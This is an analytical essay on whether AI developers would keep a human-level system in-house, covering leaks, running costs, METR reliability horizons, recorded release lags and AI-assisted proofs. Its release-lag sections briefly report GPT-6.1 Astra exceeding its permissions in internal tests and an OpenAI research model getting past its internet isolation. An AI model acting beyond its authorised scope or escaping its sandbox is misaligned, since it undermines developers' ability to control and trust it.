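Keeping a system secret is less valuable if news of it is likely to leak anyway. Word of Claude Mythos Preview leaked before Anthropic announced it. Buck, who works outside the frontier developers, often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. His median guess is that a job inside such a company would give him about as much useful information as seeing two and a half months into the future, which suggests that secrets do not last long. But rivals who hear a leak learn only that something is possible, and perhaps roughly how to do it. They do not get the model. Buck and Anders also think that people might stop sharing gossip if AI began to speed up research dramatically.

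Staff may want recognition for what they have done with the system. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved for more than 150 years. He called the timing "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait (Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). An MIT researcher said that he had checked the proof on his own computer, though mathematicians had not yet fully examined it.

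A company with a hidden human-level system might have hundreds of employees with results like this. The company could let them publish and still keep the model private, although rivals would learn something about the system from every impressive result. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to stay quiet if a leak would damage the company.

A developer also learns from real use. Buck and Anders note that ChatGPT's success in 2022 surprised even the people who had worked on it, who had been able to talk to the model for months. Outsiders find uses and faults that staff don't think to look for, and their spending shows which uses matter. A developer could learn some of this from a few selected partners, but it would probably learn less about uses nobody had thought of, because it would have to choose the partners before knowing who would find those uses.

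### Slightly weaker systems

Even a developer that kept the first human-level system inside might be only slightly ahead of what the public could buy. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano observed that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. We should therefore expect somebody to build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first. That version would be extremely valuable, so companies would have strong reasons to sell it, and the economy would start to change before human-level AI arrived.

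Christiano later made his expectation testable in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. If he is right, people outside AI companies will notice the change well before AI can double the economy in a year.

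Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued with Christiano about the essay at length in 2021. He expects a more abrupt change, because he thinks a small improvement can sometimes make an enormous difference. Human brains are not radically different from those of chimpanzees, for example, but only humans have built cities and rockets. If he is right, an AI slightly below human level might be worth far less than a human-level one, and its sale would give the public little warning of what was coming. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

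So far, frontier models have developed more as Christiano described, with companies selling a series of systems that each improve on the last. If progress continued at about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer two months ahead of the best public model would have a system only 2.5 points better. That difference could still matter a great deal if it included the last few skills a system needed to work without supervision.

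Christiano's argument limits the gap only at the moment the developer finishes the system. The gap can still grow afterwards if the developer uses the system to speed up its own research.

The same argument helps explain how a developer could afford to wait. If slightly weaker systems are on sale first and are as valuable as Christiano expects, the leading developer will already be earning a great deal from them, and could use that income to fund itself while keeping the human-level system for research. But the income would shrink as rivals caught up with the older models. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts are possible, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A developer a few weeks ahead could therefore rely on its older models for only a few weeks before rivals were selling something as good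 as the system it was keeping inside.

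## Would the first such system be cheap and reliable enough to sell?

A developer might be unable to sell its human-level system straight away, even if it wanted to. The system might match a skilled person only at great expense, or only some of the time. Either problem could keep it in-house for months without anyone deciding to withhold it.

### How many copies could the developer run?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, expected running costs to be low because training a model takes far more computation than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, he adapted figures from Cotra's report on biological anchors and assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train a human-level system and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run it. On those figures, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.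 The developer could therefore use the computers that trained the system to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

His training run is 2,000 times the size of Grok 4's. For a smaller run, the number of copies that the same computers can run at once is

copies = *C* ÷ (*T* × *F* × *s*).

*C* is the computation used in training, *T* is the length of the training run in seconds, *F* is the computation needed to produce one token (a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word), and *s* is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days requires computers that do about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, those computers can run about 640,000 copies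 at once.

Each of these copies uses 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, as Karnofsky assumed. Together they would do about 160,000 years of work in 90 days. His figure is 2,000 times larger only because he assumed a training run 2,000 times larger.

Chips usually do less useful arithmetic when they run a model than when they train one. They have to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, and they wait while the weights arrive. Serving many users together spreads this delay but does not remove it. The system might also need many attempts at each task before one succeeds. The example run requires about 184,000 H100s, which cost $2 an hour each to rent, so these two problems have the following effects:

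| Assumption | Copies working at once | Chip cost per hour for each |
|---|---|---|
| Chips as efficient as in training | 640,000 | $0.57 |
| A tenth as efficient | 64,000 | $5.70 |
| A tenth as efficient, with 100 parallel attempts at each task | 640 | $570 |

In the last row, each "copy" is a group of a hundred copies working on the same task. The groups never stop, so 640 of them work as many hours as about 2,800 full-time employees. That would greatly help a research department, but the developer could not sell it to millions of subscribers.

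A developer would probably have more chips than it used for one training run. Colossus 2 has about eight times as many chips as the example, so it could run about 5 million copies in the best case and 5,000 in the worst. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects the computers used to train a powerful system to be able to run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is plausible for clusters the size of Colossus 2 if the system doesn't need many attempts at each task.

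### The price of an hour's work

At 50 tokens a second, a copy of the system produces 180,000 tokens an hour. If the developer charges $10 per million tokens, the customer pays $1.80 an hour for one copy, or $180 an hour for 100 parallel attempts. But if the chips ran at a tenth of their training efficiency, that price would not cover their cost. The developer would have to charge more than $30 per million tokens, and 100 parallel attempts would cost about $570 an hour.

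An employer who pays a professional $150,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work pays $75 an hour. On these figures the system is either far cheaper than a person or several times as expensive. However, an hour of its work may be worth more than an hour of a person's. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If the system worked five times as fast as a person, replacing an hour of human work would cost $36 rather than $180, or $114 rather than $570. The system might therefore compete with expensive professionals even if it made 100 attempts at every task.

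In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) examines what would happen if AI developers improved their systems mainly by spending more on inference. He points out that if a system needs 100 times as much inference, its developer can immediately use it for only 1% as many tasks. He thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. If so, policymakers could see demonstrations and safety researchers could study the technology before these systems had much effect on the economy.

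A developer might accept such high running costs because they would let it reach human level sooner. An earlier version of the report, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb:

effective gain = gain from pre-training + 0.7 × gain from inference,

with every gain counted in factors of ten. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Under this rule, using 100 times as much inference improves a system about as much as 25 times as much pre-training. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, so a 25-fold increase takes two years. A developer willing to pay for the extra inference could therefore have a human-level system about two years before it could train one that was cheap to run. The rule is rough, and Ord notes that the benefit of extra inference often levels off after it has increased by a few factors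 of ten.

Heavy inference also changes who can use a new capability. For a while, rich and poor people used the same chatbots. Then OpenAI introduced a subscription at ten times the usual price for the version that uses the most inference. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said he expects such differences to grow.

Publishing the weights would not help poorer users much if the system needed this much computation. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, Princeton's 300 H100s could run about one worker. Ord argues that stealing the weights would also be less attractive, because a thief would still have to pay for inference. The weights would still help users with only a few very important problems to solve, such as a hedge fund or a group seeking help with a chemical weapon, because they could afford thousands of dollars for one answer.

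The first such system could be expensive for only a short time, because a developer can distil an expensive system into a cheap one. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a search program used the network to look many moves ahead, and the researchers trained the network to predict what the slower search would choose. They repeated this for 40 days. With search, the final version had an estimated rating of 5,185, against the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network without search reached 3,055, roughly the level of a professional.

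Nobody knows how far this would work for language models, since most jobs have no clear winner to learn from. But the possibility gives a developer a reason to use an expensive human-level system internally first, even if it plans to sell the result. The 640 workers could spend their first months producing training data for a version that costs a hundredth as much.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

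Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. If the price of human-level work fell even tenfold a year, $570 an hour would become $57 after one year and $5.70 after two.

OpenAI's latest release continues this pattern, at least by the company's own figures. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched eleven weeks earlier. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher at less than a third of the cost.

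The cost fell further than the token price because customers pay for all the tokens a model uses, including those in failed attempts:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate.

This assumes the customer can retry until an attempt succeeds. On another of OpenAI's tests, the new model used 22% fewer output tokens. Together with the 20% price cut, that reduces the cost of the output by 38%, even if the success rate stays the same.

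The same formula makes comparisons between companies easy to dispute. OpenAI says its new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost per task. But it ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and its own model at a setting called "xhigh". A model at its maximum setting may use many more tokens for a small gain in score. The scores also covered different numbers of tasks, 122 for OpenAI's model and 113 for Anthropic's.

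While a given level of ability gets cheaper, people spend more to get the most out of the newest models. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Ord described an AI system that wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that takes a person a couple of minutes. The encyclopaedia's 44 million words are about 60 million tokens, which would cost $600 at $10 per million tokens.

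AI developers already use their own models on a scale that few customers could afford. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at customer prices, 62% more than in September. Over a full year, that daily rate would come to nearly $900,000. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Running the models presumably costs OpenAI less than its list prices, so its staff can afford uses that would be too expensive for a customer.

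The best evidence that cost could delay a release comes from Anthropic, which in March 2026 accidentally exposed what it described as early drafts of an announcement for Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the drafts called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. The drafts also included a plan to release the model slowly because of its hacking abilities, so they don't show how long cost alone would have delayed it.

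A high running cost doesn't necessarily keep a product off the market, since the developer can charge more. A law firm that bills $1,000 an hour might pay $570 an hour for the system. Cost is more likely to delay general availability than to prevent all sales. A developer that expected the price to fall tenfold within a year might wait for the cheaper version before advertising the system to everybody.

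### How often does it succeed?

METR measures a model's reliability by its "time horizon", a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve to estimate how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

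METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR had little to test the model on at that length.

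For many products, even 80% is far too low. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply the chance falls. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% give a *b* of about 0.85. The second column of this table extends that curve to higher success rates:

| Success rate | Horizon on the original figures | Horizon after possible corrections |
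|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 11 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 95% | about 30 minutes | about 65 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | about 17 minutes |

The last column uses corrections from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR is unsure how long many of its tasks take people. One way of correcting for this would lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though both figures are very uncertain. Applying both corrections to Mythos makes its 99% horizon four times as long.

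The bottom rows of the table are therefore unreliable. METR (2026) says it would need about 300 very different tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. The table does show how quickly the horizon can shrink as the required reliability rises. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay about the models of 2025, found the same pattern, with the horizon falling from one hour at 50% reliability to 15 minutes at 80% and less than a minute at 99%.

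Repeated attempts help less than an average success rate of 50% would suggest. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With that pattern, even 100 attempts at each task would solve only about two-thirds of the tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. Somebody would also have to pick out the correct attempt.

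People fail too, so human-level AI may not require 99% reliability on a week-long task. It is harder to say whether a system counts as human-level if it can do nearly all of a skilled person's work but succeeds much less often than the person would. A developer might sincerely announce human-level AI after seeing a system do the work once, and still need months to make it dependable.

### Tests and real work

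METR's newest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

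The models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming and mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a good research direction is much harder, because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

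Records from AI companies also show that agents are less reliable at real work than on the tests. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies that they succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers.

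Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths that people infer from benchmark scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure, and he thinks the gap is growing. Naam reads the 80% horizon for Mythos on METR's chart as four hours rather than three, but this makes little difference to his argument.

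Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. The rest of the gap suggests that real work is harder for AI than neat test problems with automatic scoring. Still, OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so the models are improving at real work too.

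Forecasters have mostly expected reliability to improve slowly. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 2037 from the public. Increasing the length of task that models complete 80% of the time from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. That would take about five months if this length grows at METR's latest rate for 50% success. In that case even the superforecasters were too cautious about this test, though they may still turn out to be right about real work.

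### Who checks the work?

A system that succeeds half the time can be very useful to someone who can recognise its failures. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) contrasts two users of the same model. A researcher can run it and keep only the good results. A company that sends the output straight to its customers needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field.

These thresholds follow from the cost of mistakes. Checking is worthwhile as long as

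chance of failure × damage from a failure > cost of checking.

If a check costs $60 and catches every error, and an undetected error costs $2,000, the user should keep checking until the system succeeds 97% of the time. That threshold rises to 99.7% if an undetected error costs $20,000. METR similarly notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%.

The first human-level system would therefore probably be useful to its developer before it was ready to work unsupervised for customers. The developer's researchers can judge its code, and a failed experiment wastes some computing time but harms nobody outside the company. An insurance company, by contrast, may have no quick way to tell that the system has misread a policy, and the mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

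Reliability affects what the developer can sell more than whether it can sell anything. Programmers already pay for AI tools that often fail, because they can test the code. A developer could sell a human-level system to customers who check its work, and promise unsupervised work later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but will reach 90% success only on tasks that would take hours or days.

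### From products to adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that even after AI works, it will take decades to spread through the economy, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate improvements in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products. Adoption takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they stopped arranging their machines around a central steam engine and redesigned their buildings.

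METR's results on judgement fit this view. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

But some organisations have adopted new models very quickly. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to look for security faults in Firefox and fixed a record 423 security issues in April 2026, weeks after the model's existence leaked. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for the whole of 2025. Revenue doesn't measure how much most people's work has changed, and much of the early demand has come from programmers, who already work on computers and can check the output. Still, such fast growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that adoption always takes decades.

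A human-level system might also spread faster than electricity did, because it could use a firm's existing software, read its manuals and do much of the work of setting itself up. Hospitals and courts would probably still adopt it slowly, because it could not give itself a medical licence or accept legal responsibility for an error.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most customers, an early release would bring in less money at first, which weakens the commercial argument for selling quickly. The developer would also get far more use from the system than its customers would, even if sales began on the first day, because its researchers could start working with it immediately, while a bank might need a year to approve it.

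## How long have the strongest models been kept inside so far?

Developers already have access to each new model before the public does. Where the dates are good enough to measure this head start, it has lasted between about one and ten months, and a few strong models have never gone on sale. None of these models is generally accepted as human-level, so their history only suggests how a company might treat a human-level model.

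### GPT-4, o1 and the pressure to release

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began selling it to ChatGPT subscribers in March 2023, a delay that Buck and Anders put at about seven months. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer and more accurate. Some people outside the company were already using GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had started testing a new version of Bing, its search engine, in February and confirmed only in March that it ran on GPT-4.

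OpenAI kept o1 secret for longer. It was the company's first model to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Buck and Anders count ten months, from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview. But Q* was an early stage of the work, and OpenAI may have trained the model it sold much later, so ten months is a better estimate of how long OpenAI knew the method worked than of how long it had o1.

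The starting date is a problem for other models too. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and an improved one, under the same name, in October. The lag between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October one.

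OpenAI's lead has shrunk a lot since ChatGPT appeared, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could still "afford to sit on a leading model for seven months". They think competition has shortened these delays, but this is an informed impression, since they give no dates for the quicker releases.

A case from July 2025 fits their view less well, because neither OpenAI nor Google put its best mathematical model on general sale straight away, despite intense competition that summer. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, but said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Less than three weeks later it began selling GPT-5, which was a different model. Google gave its own model, which had the same score, to a small group of mathematicians and sold subscribers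 a faster version that reached only bronze-medal standard.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published unusually precise dates for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic spent 24 hours beforehand reviewing whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, the first time it had done such a review before giving staff a new model.

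Because of the leak in March, outsiders knew about the model within about five weeks of its first internal use. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave access to partners that maintain important software, 42 days after its own staff got access.

Ordinary customers never got Mythos Preview, but in June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class. Customers could therefore buy something comparable three to four months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. The developer of a human-level system might likewise never sell the original but sell a similar model within months.

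The main reason Anthropic gave for withholding the model was that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the company to withhold the model. Managers chose to do so, and other managers could have sold it under the same rules.

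Cost may also have been a reason, since the leaked drafts described the model as very expensive to serve. But Anthropic let its partners use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, which is some evidence that its stated reason was sincere. A company that was only short of chips would limit how much each customer used the model, and would have little reason to restrict what they used it for.

### Anthropic's Model 2

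In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, in a report on the risks from its models, and said it did not plan to sell it in any form. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff were using Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic considered it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for many internal tasks.

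How much stronger Model 2 was depends on the test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress at the recent rate. He also reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is the older of those two models and still beat Mythos 5 by 4.5 points, so small differences in score don't mean much, but Model 2 led both by at least 8 points.

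Mowshowitz thinks the index understates the model, because Anthropic may not have trained it in the general skills that customers want. He suggests Anthropic might be keeping it inside because it is too specialised to sell, because it is dangerous, or because its release could help competitors speed up their own work.

Anthropic's explanation was more mundane. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company saying it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". This is plausible because preparing a model for sale takes further training, safety tests and chips to serve customers, which may not be worthwhile for a model that is a month ahead and will soon have a successor. But Anthropic's staff used the model heavily, so an "exploratory" model can still be important.

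Model 2 is the best-documented example of a company using one of its strongest systems only for its own work, which Stix and colleagues predicted. It is a mild example because Anthropic was selling models of roughly the same class at the time, and customers were missing a modest improvement rather than a new kind of ability.

### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over hacking concerns too. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules, and it slowed the release. Selected customers got Astra on 3 September, 27 days later. Staff had already been testing the model by 7 August, so it was kept inside for more than 27 days, though the exact time is unknown.

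On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it had no permission to do.

OpenAI also had trouble in training at the time. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past the barriers separating it from the internet. OpenAI described the pause in a safety statement on 18 November, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) gives the dates.

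GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so subscribers got their next model two to seven weeks late.

This is probably the clearest case of a company dropping its plan to sell a frontier model because of how the model behaved. OpenAI withheld the model permanently, but the delay was very short because a model with a higher version number was on sale within two months of the news.

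### The recorded lags

The table leaves out people who tested a model on the developer's behalf, such as safety researchers and government agencies, because they often had access before anyone else outside the developer. "By" means that the date of first internal use is unknown, and the date given is one when the model certainly existed.

| Model | Earliest date inside | First outside access | General availability | Lag to general availability | Reason given | Source |
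|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of pre-training | February 2023, through Bing | March 2023 | about 7 months | Safety and accuracy | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | By November 2023, as Q* | September 2024 | September 2024, as a preview | about 10 months | None known | Buck and Anders |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | January–April 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 | 2–5 months | None known | Amodei |
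| OpenAI's Olympiad model | By July 2025 | None known | Not under that description | Unknown | Experimental research | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never; Fable 5 in June | 3–4 months, counting Fable 5 | Hacking ability | Anthropic |
| Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | None | None planned | None | Exploratory version | Axios |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026 | at least 27 days | Hacking ability | Axios |
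| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | None | Shelved | None | Exceeded its authorised scope | Reuters |

The measurable lags are shorter in 2026 than they were for GPT-4 and o1, as Buck and Anders would expect. But the comparison overstates the drop, because GPT-4's seven months start at the end of pre-training, while the count for Mythos starts when staff could use it widely, after at least some of the later training. If GPT-4's count also started with in-house use, the drop would be from about six months to three or four.

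The table also includes three models from the past 18 months that never reached the public under their own names, and Mythos Preview, which went only to partners. None of the older models in the table was withheld in either way. Developers may now be withholding more models, or they may always have withheld some and only recently begun to talk about them.

### Mathematics as a measure of the gap

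Mathematical proofs are some of the best public evidence of what unreleased models can do, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that produced it.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had produced a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of them lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

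An employee who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while the employee mostly sent encouragement. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,240 at the $40 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. Many university departments could afford that, so if nobody outside had managed the same thing, the price of the tokens was probably not what stopped them.

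Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it on short notice. Claude and another employee wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The result is therefore fairly secure, but it does not mean the Riemann hypothesis is nearly proved. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American there was "no pathway" from these methods to the hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% would not prove it, because exceptions among infinitely many points can be rare enough to make up 0% of the total.

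An unreleased OpenAI model produced far more results. In September the company claimed that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the model behind that claim. Many came with Lean proofs, but TNW reported that OpenAI warned the rest could contain errors. The 722 manuscripts therefore should not be counted as 722 established theorems. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results in the October release, most of them from a single prompt.

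Models on sale have also done new mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra resolved or made "substantial progress" on problems that had been open for decades, in fields from geometry to cryptography. Internal and public models therefore differ in how many mathematical problems they can solve and how hard those problems are. Measuring that gap would require giving both models the same problems and the same budget, and counting failures as well as successes. If only successes are counted, a company that tries 10,000 problems and publishes 300 solutions looks better than one that tries 100 and publishes 50.

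### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November has been checked much more than the October manuscripts. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written version that a mathematician could read. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that he did not say in the announcement which version of Claude he had used. The outlet's later article, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes it as an internal version.

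A proof in Lean can still mislead people. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed the necessary checks eight days before the announcement. Reviewers must confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean.

The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, did all this in about a day. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct. They used several independent checking programs, two of them formally proven unable to accept a false result. According to Eisenstadt and Metz, Andrew Sutherland, the MIT researcher who had checked the proof, had seen at least three more verifications by other mathematicians. Hindustan Times'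 *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is about as strong a confirmation as anyone can offer for now, because no human could read so much code.

Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland's checks covered the version for Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of relatives of the zeta function, but the proof does not cover broader versions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the original problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. Maynard was excited by the proof but noted that no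 person yet fully understands it.

This result shows the model's own ability less clearly than the one in August, because Alpöge is a professional mathematician who had worked with Claude for months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he adapted a 1969 method by replacing a step that fails for whole numbers with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. An expert with free tokens and months to spend might also get much further with a public model than its usual customers do. Still, mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and by 2026 most of them could use public models, so an unusually strong internal model probably made a difference.

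### OpenAI's training measurements

OpenAI has since published a more direct measure of its unreleased models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives figures for how well they predict text after pre-training. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*,

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the last one is for token *N*. A lower figure is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the values in the second column. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to the typical probabilities (geometric means) in the third.

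| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to the model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another, even though these steps look small. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which value.

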